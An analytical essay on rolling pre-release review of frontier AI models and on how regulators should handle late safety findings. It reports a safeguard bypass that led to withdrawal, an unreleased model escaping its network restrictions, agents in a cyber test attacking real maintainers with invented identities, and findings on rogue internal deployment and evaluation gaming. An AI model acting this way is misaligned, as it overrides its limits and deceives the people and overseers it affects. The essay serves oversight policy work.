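Developers reduce the risk by keeping the work on their own premises. OpenAI provides the devices that Transluce's staff will use, and Anthropic gives METR's team equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This makes copying harder, but it also lets the developer control the reviewers' tools and perhaps see what they are investigating. Anthropic itself has written that evaluators should not depend operationally on the company they evaluate, and this arrangement arguably does not meet that standard.

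A government reviewer could keep more of the evidence, under its own security rules. ARI would exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests. Anthropic would forbid evaluators to copy or retain confidential information and would require security in proportion to their access. A ban on retaining anything would hamper a rolling review, because a panel meeting in May might need the records behind a finding from March. The developer could store the records instead, and an independent party could keep a copy of their digital fingerprints so that reviewers could detect later changes.

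Confidentiality also makes it harder for the public to check the reviewers. Reviewers should probably at least disclose what kind of evidence a company removed and whether a conclusion depended on it, as METR does. The unredacted report should also go to someone with the power to act on it, which in a mandatory system would be the regulator.

### Models at work before release

A developer can use a model internally long before asking anyone for permission to release it. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, METR's Frontier Risk Report found that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". These are small operations in which a model pursues its own goals inside the company, such as getting more computing power.

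Some of the most capable models may never reach the public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July, and Mowshowitz thought even a delay of about a month had become long.

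A government that gets access to models 30 days before release would never see a model that is only used internally. ARI addresses this by counting internal use as deployment, so its safety standards and examinations would apply to internal models too. Anthropic proposes that risk reports cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones, but the reports would come every six months, which could easily be too late.

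The FDA's control over a drug begins when a company opens an investigational file before trials in people, rather than when it applies to sell the drug. The corresponding point for AI would be when a developer first lets its staff use a model widely, or gives the model access to important internal systems. The first batches would be due then and would include the security arrangements, the plan for monitoring the model and the early capability tests.

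At that point, reviewers would need more than test results. Apollo Research notes that many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Reviewers would have to inspect those controls while people were using the model. Examiners stationed at the company could also notice if staff started using the model before the review was finished, whereas a regulator waiting for a release application would have no way of knowing.

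## How much release delay rolling review could remove

Rolling review removes delay by moving work from after the end of training to before it. At present there is often little to move, because external testers get so few days with a model. These figures come from miclchen, who collected published testing times with an AI model's help and spot-checked the results:

| Model | Released | Tester | Testing time |
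| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
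| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Anthropic's *System Cards* for Opus 4.5 (2025) and Opus 4.6 (2026) confirm the institute's figures. The sample may still be unrepresentative, because for many models nobody published how long the testers had. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that gave outsiders more than 20 business days, which the EU Code considers the minimum appropriate for most serious risks.

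Rolling review can't help testers who have no access to a model before its release. The AI Security Institute had no such access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, so it could not test the model while Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described reports that the institute would not get OpenAI's new models either.

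### More testing or a shorter wait

Where testers get about a week, rolling review would mainly give them more time. Charnock and colleagues think testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, using methods they already have. With more time, testers can design tests for the particular model, fix tests that don't work and repeat the others to get more reliable results.

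Apollo Research received one snapshot of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. The model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial new experiments. These would have taken a long time to develop, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic had been testing snapshots throughout training. If it had shared some of them, Apollo could have started on the new experiments sooner, without Anthropic having to delay the release.

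Anthropic already runs some of its slow tests on early snapshots. For Opus 4.5, it ran the biological trials with human participants and the expert attacks on an earlier snapshot because these tests took longer. It then compared the snapshot with the released model on automated tests and concluded that the two performed equally well. The AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final model.

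External testing already sometimes doesn't delay a release. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 on 9 April, two weeks before OpenAI released it. More time also wouldn't let testers answer every question. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrote that ordinary testing before release can't show whether models are learning to evade a company's monitoring. Finding that out takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

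Rolling review could shorten a mandatory wait before release. Suppose a developer had to give testers the EU Code's 20 business days, or four weeks, after training ended. If testers could do three weeks of that work on earlier snapshots, the wait would fall from 28 days to 7. Rolling review might also shorten the American government's access period of up to 30 days before release. In either case, the developer would save time only if it could release the model as soon as the reviewers finished.

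### A timing model

A simple model shows how much time rolling review could save. Suppose one team reviews the batches in order. Batch *i* arrives on day *a*ᵢ and takes *r*ᵢ days to review. The team finishes it on day

*F*ᵢ = max(*F*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᵢ

The team starts each batch when it arrives or when the previous batch is done, whichever is later. Day 0 is the end of training, so negative numbers are days before it. In this invented example, each of four batches takes 10 days:

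| Batch | Arrives | Review starts | Review ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Day −90 | Day −90 | Day −80 |
| 2 | Day −45 | Day −45 | Day −35 |
| 3 | Day −14 | Day −14 | Day −4 |
| 4 | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 10 |

Under complete-file review, the team would start all four batches on day 0 and finish on day 40. Rolling review saves 30 days.

Now suppose the last batch contains a finding that undermines two of the earlier ones. The team has to redo them, which takes another 20 days, and finishes on day 30. If the probability of this is *p*, the expected delay is

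10 + 20*p* days

If there is a one-in-four chance that the team has to redo two batches, the average wait is 15 days. But the developer will wait either 10 days or 30, which makes it hard to plan a launch. Even if the team always had to redo two batches, rolling review would be 10 days faster than complete-file review, though it would take 60 days of work instead of 40.

Bridging tests also add to the wait. If they take *b* days after training ends, the expected delay becomes 10 + *b* + 20*p*. With five days of bridging tests and the same one-in-four chance (*p* = 0.25), the expected delay is 20 days, so the expected saving falls from 25 days to 20. Nobody has reviewed enough models this way to estimate *p*.

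The team doesn't need to start the first two batches so early. If it waited until day −30, it would finish them by day −10 and the third by day 0, and would still complete the review on day 10. The reviewers would lose two months of early warning, but they could examine later snapshots, so their findings would probably be more current. A regulator that cares mostly about the release date could therefore start quite late, while one worried about models inside the company would want to start sooner.

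### What limits the saving

The review can't end before the team has finished the last batch. In the example, that batch contains a quarter of the work. If it took 25 days and the other three took five days each, complete-file review would still end on day 40, but rolling review would end on day 25, which would halve the saving to 15 days.

For AI, the last batch of evidence includes attacks on the complete safeguards, tests of the release version and the full safety argument. Some of this may be quick. The AI Security Institute got past an earlier version of GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, but couldn't check the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. A few days reserved at the end for testing a correctly configured version might have been enough to find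 out, and earlier review could not have replaced that testing.

A shortage of reviewers causes a backlog. If a half-sized team needed 20 days for each batch, it would still be working on the third when the fourth arrived, and would finish the fourth on day 26. Complete-file review would finish on day 80. Rolling review would therefore save 54 days instead of 30, but the developer would wait longer than with a full-sized team.

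The same thing happens if two developers submit at once. If both send batches on the dates in the example and one full-sized team alternates between them, the team finishes the first developer's model on day 16 and the second's on day 26. Under complete-file review, one developer would wait 40 days and the other 80. Whichever developer the team placed second would probably object, since a ten-day lead over a competitor can be valuable.

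Reviewers will also spend time on models that never reach the public. If developers abandon one training run in four just before the last batch, the team does 30 days of work on an abandoned model for every three models released, which adds 10 days of work per release. If half of the released models also need two batches redone, the average rises by another 10 days, to 60. The regulator would then need 50% more reviewers than under complete-file review. EMA had the same problem on a smaller scale when CureVac withdrew. For AI, the work isn't necessarily wasted, because the developer may still use the model internally.

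### How much of the vaccines' speed came from rolling review

Rolling review accounted for only a small part of the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the EU licensed BioNTech's vaccine a little over 11 months later. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the fastest before then, took about four years in the 1960s. The difference is roughly 37 months, and EMA's rolling review probably saved slightly less than two of them, about 5%.

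Overlapping trials probably saved much more time. BioNTech gave its vaccine to the first volunteers in late April 2020, and the large trial began three months later, while researchers were still following people in the early trials. Companies usually wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next, because they lose most of the money if the product fails. Developers also had a head start from years of research on RNA vaccines and related coronaviruses.

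High infection rates also saved time. In the main analysis of Pfizer's trial, researchers counted 170 cases while observing each participant for an average of 44 days. At half the infection rate, they would have had to observe the same people for about 44 more days to see as many cases, which is almost as much time as rolling review saved.

Advance manufacturing shortened the wait for doses after licensing but did not change the licensing date. Companies built up stocks before they had permission to sell them, and Americans began receiving Pfizer's vaccine three days after the FDA authorised it.

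Rolling review would probably account for a larger share of any time saved on AI than it did for vaccines. EMA's assessors mostly read the results of trials that the companies ran, whereas external testers of AI often run the tests themselves. If they start during training, both the testing and the reading of results overlap with training, which is closer to what the vaccine companies did with their trials. The testers also don't have to wait for people to fall ill. But rolling review wouldn't make training faster, so it could save at most the length of the review.

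### The case against drug-style approval

Critics of an "FDA for AI" argue that delay also does harm, which regulators tend to overlook. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay responding to Hassett's suggestion that developers prove their models safe, starts with the example of beta blockers. The FDA first approved propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs cost thousands of lives a year.

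People blame the FDA when an approved drug does unexpected harm, but hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting for a good drug to be approved, so officials have a reason to be too cautious. The essay argues that AI would make this problem worse, because delaying a drug affects patients with one disease, while delaying a model could hold back medicine, cybersecurity and the rest of the economy at once. Models are also replaced within 10 to 15 months, so even a short delay takes up a noticeable part of the time a model would be in use.

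This is a serious argument, but two of its comparisons are weaker than they look. The essay contrasts the life of a model with the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug, but most of that time is research and trials, not waiting for the FDA. Also, if every model is delayed by 40 days, each one can still have its full useful life. Users are always 40 days behind, but they have the previous model in the meantime, so what they lose is the difference between the two models over those 40 days. That loss could still be very large if the new model can find treatments or security flaws that the old one can't.

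Rolling review answers the part of this argument that concerns time spent on the review itself. Let *B* be the benefit lost for each day of delay, *D* the number of days, *H* the size of a possible disaster and *s* the chance that the review prevents it. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewers, the review is worth its delay if

*s* × *H* > *D* × *B*

If the disaster would be as bad as losing 10,000 days of the model's benefits, a review that delays release by 40 days is worthwhile only when it has more than a 0.4% chance of preventing the disaster. With a 10-day delay, the chance only has to exceed 0.1%. A critic who thinks the tests are nearly useless could still reject both delays.

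Many delays have other causes, however. Propranolol was approved for high blood pressure ten years after its first approval, and reading the evidence can't have taken most of that time. An agency that asks for too much evidence will still ask for it under rolling review, and may use the extra months to ask more questions.

Which kind of delay has occurred is sometimes hard to tell. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in a limited preview for trusted partners, at the US government's request, and planned to continue testing during the preview. Callahan, in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*, dates the government's clearance to 26 June 2026 and the model's launch to 9 July, 13 days later. Earlier testing might have removed some of those days if officials were waiting for test results, but not if they had some other concern.

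OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability (The Next Web, 2026). Rolling review is unlikely to remove a delay like that, since testing is meant to find such dangers. But it might reveal them earlier, giving the developer more time to build safeguards before the planned release.

Governments and companies could also use the extra time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) proposes a voluntary testing period with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, after which the federal cybersecurity agency could fund their precautions. If testers discovered a new hacking ability in a model a month before training ended, those organisations could start repairing their systems a month sooner. The testers would have to warn them without telling attackers what to look for.

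Rolling review doesn't address the objection that the standards are unclear or political. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that no one knows what made Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. It opposes FDA-style approval for AI but thinks the present arrangement may be worse, because a formal process would at least require published reasons and allow appeals. Without a published standard, developers wouldn't know what evidence to include in the early batches.

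The essay's warning about small companies may apply more strongly to rolling review. Large developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff and can survive a delayed launch, while start-ups and university laboratories often can't. Rolling review would shorten the delay, but developers would need staff to prepare batches of evidence and answer questions for months. A regulator could limit the burden by requiring review only for the most capable models, or by letting small developers choose complete-file review. The essay also argues that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech may violate the First Amendment, and reviewing the evidence earlier would not remove that objection.

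## What should happen when a late finding contradicts an AI sign-off

Under rolling review, testers would approve some of the safety evidence on a model before the rest exists, and some of those approvals will turn out to be wrong. If a mistake comes to light before release, the testers can ask for a delay, much as EMA could with BioNTech's manufacturing data. After release, somebody has to decide whether to interrupt a product that people already use. The US government faced that decision in June 2026 with no agreed way to make it.

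### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. In the weeks before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous requests. Anthropic says it warned at launch that narrower bypasses existed for every model and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

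Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of Amazon's report, it ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the security concern in any detail, and officials had described the bypass only verbally. Anthropic had to work out which report they probably meant.

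CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export controls were poorly suited to the problem, because an American could have misused the bypass as easily as a foreigner, and the order locked out foreign employees who might have helped to fix it.

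Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks this kind of request. It stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

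Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in presenting the bypass as minor. The government has explained much less. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order, but the Cato Institute complains that the order came without a report of any expert evaluation and that the public learned of the bypass from the press. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of their view, and it makes the length of the withdrawal harder to understand.

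There is a reasonable case for the government's first step. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Officials who heard that someone had got past the safeguards on the same underlying model could not immediately know what else the method would make possible. A restriction of a few days would have given them time to find out.

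### What the government had approved

It is unclear whether the government had signed off on Fable 5. The Cato Institute writes that Anthropic claimed to have received assurances that the model was safe, but Anthropic's statements of 12 and 30 June mention only joint testing with the government, not any assurance or approval. Most likely, officials helped test the safeguards and raised no objection that stopped the launch, and the two sides could later interpret this differently.

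A written statement of what the government had agreed to would have shown whether Amazon's finding contradicted it. If the government had agreed only that testers had found no universal jailbreak, the finding was consistent with that, because the bypass was narrow. If it had agreed that ordinary users could not get Fable 5 to demonstrate an exploit, the finding disproved that.

The two sides also had no common standard of evidence. Anthropic thought a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and the government never published what it thought would justify a recall. There was no established route of appeal either. Anthropic got the controls lifted through private talks. It might have gone to court instead, but a ruling could easily have taken longer.

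Some of these gaps remained two months later. When officials briefed selected companies on their testing framework in August, the companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would carry it out, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework also did not define the idea of a sufficient national risk, which it relied on.

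### Ranking a bypass by severity

After the withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The June proposal has four criteria:

| Criterion | Question | A high score means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far does the bypass take a user beyond existing tools? | It speeds up even experts considerably |
| Breadth | For how many different attacks does it work? | One technique works for many |
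| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can someone obtain the technique? | It is already widely known |

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score very low on capability gain, because weaker models could do the same, and low on breadth. It might score higher on the other two criteria, since the method appears to have been fairly simple.

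The proposal does not explain how to combine the scores, and adding them could mislead. If each criterion runs from 0 to 3, a well-known bypass that gives users nothing new would score 0 + 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. A secret bypass that greatly helps experts with many kinds of attack, but takes weeks of skilled work, would also score 6 (3 + 3 + 0 + 0). It would be better to use the first two criteria to decide how strong the response should be and the last two to decide how quickly it must come. This fits Anthropic's description, in which the first pair covers what an attacker gains and the second covers how soon the bypass could become a real problem.

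The capability an attacker gains from a bypass also depends on what else is available. If every developer excuses a bypass by pointing to rival models that give the same help, the help available to attackers can keep rising without any single finding looking serious. Regulators could limit this by fixing the set of comparison models for a year at a time.

Anthropic's scale distinguishes bypassing a safeguard from causing danger. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says the known bypasses unblocked only requests within this margin. If any bypass could lead to a recall, developers would have a reason to shrink the margin, because a wider one gives researchers more harmless requests to unblock.

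### OpenAI's pause in September

The scale covers only users who get past safeguards. OpenAI made a different kind of late finding while training an unreleased model. According to the company's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case for the run assumed that the model had no live internet access. On 20 September, the model found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question.

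OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based work with its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company would resume only after validating its fixes and completing further adversarial testing. OpenAI also decided not to continue training the model involved, and planned a new run with better training for model behaviour.

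OpenAI had at least written down its assumptions, so it could see which ones the escape had disproved. Pausing more than the one run also made sense, because other runs probably relied on similar restrictions. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had also paused work that could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI says it then examined each workload individually to decide whether it could safely resume. Individual review is slow, but it avoids both restarting everything at once and holding up unaffected work.

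The emergency stop worked less well. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Reviewers should test the shutdown mechanism before they need it, because a right to suspend a model is of little use if the mechanism fails.

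OpenAI made these decisions itself, under considerable public pressure. It told the Associated Press that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). No outside reviewer was involved, so nobody else could check whether the company had met its own conditions for resuming.

### Misconduct by Mythos 5 after release

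Between 25 and 28 July, about a month after Mythos 5 began returning to users, the AI Security Institute gave it and several other models exercises in hacking a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

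In the worst incident, an agent tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept the change, according to Dunton (2026) in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The maintainer refused. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts were unsuccessful and caused no harm that the institute knows of. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute nevertheless called the episode "a serious security incident".

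The test conditions make the finding harder to apply to ordinary use. Neither model was commercially available in the configuration tested. The agents had open internet access but no explicit instructions about how they could use it. According to OpenAI, the institute considers this a possible contributing cause.

Anthropic's account of the testing before launch is about whether users could misuse Fable 5. The July finding was about what the model did without being asked, so even a perfect record of that testing might not have included a conclusion that the finding contradicted. Reviewers therefore need a way to handle findings that raise a new question.

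iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* says the institute also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour that it might have missed, and began adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. When iTnews reported this, Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5 to invited organisations. Two models, including Mythos 5, had come off the market because of a bypass that gave users little they couldn't get elsewhere, yet Mythos 5 stayed available after attacks on real people. Part of the difference is defensible, because Mythos 5 had few users and the test was unusual. But without a common scale, nobody can show that the two responses were consistent.

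### A procedure for reopening a finding

The procedure that follows draws on these cases. It is a suggestion, and no regulator has adopted it.

When testers sign off on part of the evidence, they record each conclusion with the tests behind it, the exact versions of the model and safeguards, and any assumptions. A safety case could serve as this record, because it already has to connect its conclusions to evidence.

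When a late finding arrives, the testers first try to reproduce it on the version in use, and give the developer the evidence in writing. They then look up which conclusions depend on anything the finding has disproved, and reopen only those. If it contradicts nothing on the record, they open a new question. Next they rank the finding by severity and choose a response:

| What the finding shows | Response | Who keeps access |
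| --- | --- | --- |
| An earlier result may be out of date, but nothing suggests danger | Bridging test | Everyone |
| A weakness gives users little they could not get elsewhere | Added safeguard | Everyone |
| A weakness gives substantial new help with serious harm in one area | Restricted access until a new safeguard passes its tests | Vetted users in that area, everyone elsewhere |
| A weakness gives such help across many areas, or the model is causing severe harm, and no narrower measure would work | Withdrawal | Only the people investigating and repairing it |

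Whichever restriction the reviewers choose, they also write down what evidence would end it. Otherwise the developer cannot know what to fix, and the reviewers can keep asking for more evidence.

Suppose testers reach five conclusions in signing off on a model. Three weeks after its release, an outside researcher reports a way to bypass its filter for hacking requests. The testers find that the method works in 60 of 200 attempts, or 30%, although they had assumed the filter would miss at most 1% of dangerous requests.

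| Conclusion at sign-off | What it rests on | Effect of the late finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model can't give serious help with biological weapons | Capability tests without refusals or filters | Stands |
| Ordinary users can't get dangerous help with hacking | Attacks on the filter | Reopened |
| Ordinary users can't automate large-scale fraud | Attacks on the same filter | Reopened |
| The model doesn't try to evade monitoring | Behaviour tests and records of internal use | Stands |
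| Outsiders can't steal the weights | Security inspection | Stands |

The first conclusion still holds because it didn't depend on the filter. If the testers had found that the model could help with biological weapons and had relied on the filter to block that help, they would have to reopen that conclusion too.

To judge severity, they set 50 hacking tasks. With the bypass, the new model completes 35, compared with 10 for the best model already widely available. The technique works for most kinds of attack and takes only two or three tries, but so far only the researcher and the testers know it. Because the bypass gives substantial new help in one area, the developer turns off advanced hacking functions on day 1 for everyone except vetted defenders. Other users can still use the model for everything else. A short test shows that the technique doesn't work for fraud, and the testers close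 that question on day 3.

The developer delivers a new filter on day 7. If the technique failed in all of 200 new attempts, the upper 95% bound on its success rate would be about 3 in 200, or 1.5%, which is above the 1% limit. The testers therefore make 600 attempts, and all of them fail, which lowers the bound to 0.5%. They also try variations, because the calculation covers only the technique they tested and a real attacker would adapt. These fail as well, and the developer restores full access on day 10.

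If the older model had also completed 35 of the tasks, the testers would have asked for a better filter but no change to access. According to Anthropic, the Amazon bypass was such a case.

### Who can order a withdrawal

A developer may dispute the severity of a finding or refuse to act on it, so the procedure needs legal force. The proposals from Americans for Responsible Innovation and Anthropic would both let the government restrict released models, but under tighter limits than those that applied in June.

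| | Order of 12 June | ARI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts | Commerce Department | Senior officials named in the law | An agency, possibly only through a court |
| Grounds | No details in the letter, according to Anthropic | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | One of four listed violations |
| Takes effect before a court rules | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
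| Time limit | The government lifted it after 18 days | 72 hours, unless the government goes to court | A set period, unless a court upholds it |
| Challenge | Private talks | Court ruling, then normal appeals | Expedited judicial review |

Under ARI's rule, the June order would have lapsed at 5:21 pm on Monday 15 June unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had asked, the order would have stayed in force while the court quickly considered the case, but would have lapsed if the court hadn't ruled within a fixed period. The court would have needed substantial evidence of severe harm. A verbal description of a bypass that weaker models could match would probably not have been enough.

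Seventy-two hours is too short to build and test a new safeguard, but it may be long enough for a first check of how serious a finding is. On the day of the order, Anthropic had already reviewed the report it thought had prompted the order and confirmed that other public models had the same ability. Government testers with access to those models could have repeated the comparison over the weekend.

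ARI's plan has a second rule that is much less favourable to developers. If someone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should stop further development or deployment until the dispute is settled. That is sensible for a serious disagreement, but a weak objection could also halt a model unless the objector had to show some evidence.

Anthropic offers its legal limits as options that lawmakers could combine. One would let the agency impose penalties only by suing the developer, with temporary measures or a faster lawsuit for imminent catastrophic risks. In extreme cases, the court could restrict a model already in use. However, the listed violations don't cover late findings well, because the one that concerns danger applies when the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation has found a significant risk of catastrophe. Amazon was neither the developer nor the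 appointed evaluator, so if the agency couldn't act on its own assessment, it might have had to wait for one of them to confirm the finding. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the evaluator to examine credible outside reports within a few days.

ARI's time limit and Anthropic's list of violations solve different problems, and a law could use both. Officials could restrict a model for 72 hours if they named the conclusion they thought was wrong and gave the developer their evidence. To extend the restriction, they would have to show a court that the danger was real, whether or not it was on the list.

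### How easily reviewers should reopen a finding

Developers submit evidence early mainly to shorten the wait at the end. If reviewers can reopen any settled question whenever they change their minds, an early sign-off doesn't shorten that wait, and the developer might as well submit everything at the end. Anthropic warned in June that recalling models over narrow bypasses would essentially stop all frontier companies from releasing new ones. It was defending its own product, but the argument is plausible if every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness. Easy withdrawal would also tempt companies to use small findings against their rivals, and might discourage well-meaning researchers from reporting them.

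Making it hard to reopen a finding is dangerous in other ways. Further training alone can make a conclusion about a snapshot wrong. Once customers depend on a model, the developer has more to lose from a correction, and the testers may not want to admit they missed something. EMA and the FDA revisited their vaccine decisions after reports of blood clots, but both had the power to collect the evidence and act on it, which most AI testers lack.

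Much of this conflict disappears if investigations are easy to start and restrictions are harder to impose. Any credible report should get a quick check. Reviewers should reopen a conclusion only if they have new evidence or find an error in how they handled the old evidence. Restrictions should depend on severity and expire unless renewed.

A temporary restriction can be justified even when a finding will probably turn out to be minor. Let *q* be the chance that it is serious, *L* the expected loss per day if it is serious and the model stays available, and *C* the daily cost of the restriction. Restricting the model makes sense while

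*q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose *L* is 100, *C* is 2, and testers initially put *q* at 5%. The expected loss is 5 a day, which is more than *C*, so they should restrict the model. If a day of testing reduces *q* to 1%, the expected loss falls to 1, which is less than *C*, so they should lift the restriction. This may be roughly how the Fable 5 case should have gone, although nobody outside the government knows what evidence it had. A narrower restriction lowers *C*, which is one reason to turn off a function before withdrawing a whole model.

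*C* is usually smaller before release because nobody outside the company depends on the model yet. Reviewers can therefore reopen findings more readily during training, and developers should expect them to. The stronger protection against reviewers changing their minds matters most for the final sign-off.

### Models that nobody can recall

All these responses assume that the developer still controls the model. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 because customers reached it through services the company could cut off. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy, run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. A later order can stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it can't withdraw the ones people already have. The same is true of stolen weights.

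Once a model's weights are public, a late finding can lead to warnings and better defences elsewhere, but the developer can't withdraw the model. Reviewers should therefore settle more questions before release. If a test on an earlier snapshot gave a reassuring result, they should repeat it on the final version where they can. They should also judge the model without its safeguards, since users can remove them.

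A developer could also offer the model through its own service first and publish the weights later, giving outsiders time to find problems while the developer could still respond. Amazon's finding led to an order within three days of Fable 5's release, so even a short wait would have been enough to catch that problem. The AI Security Institute detected the misconduct by Mythos 5 on 28 July, 49 days after release, so a one-month wait would have ended too soon.
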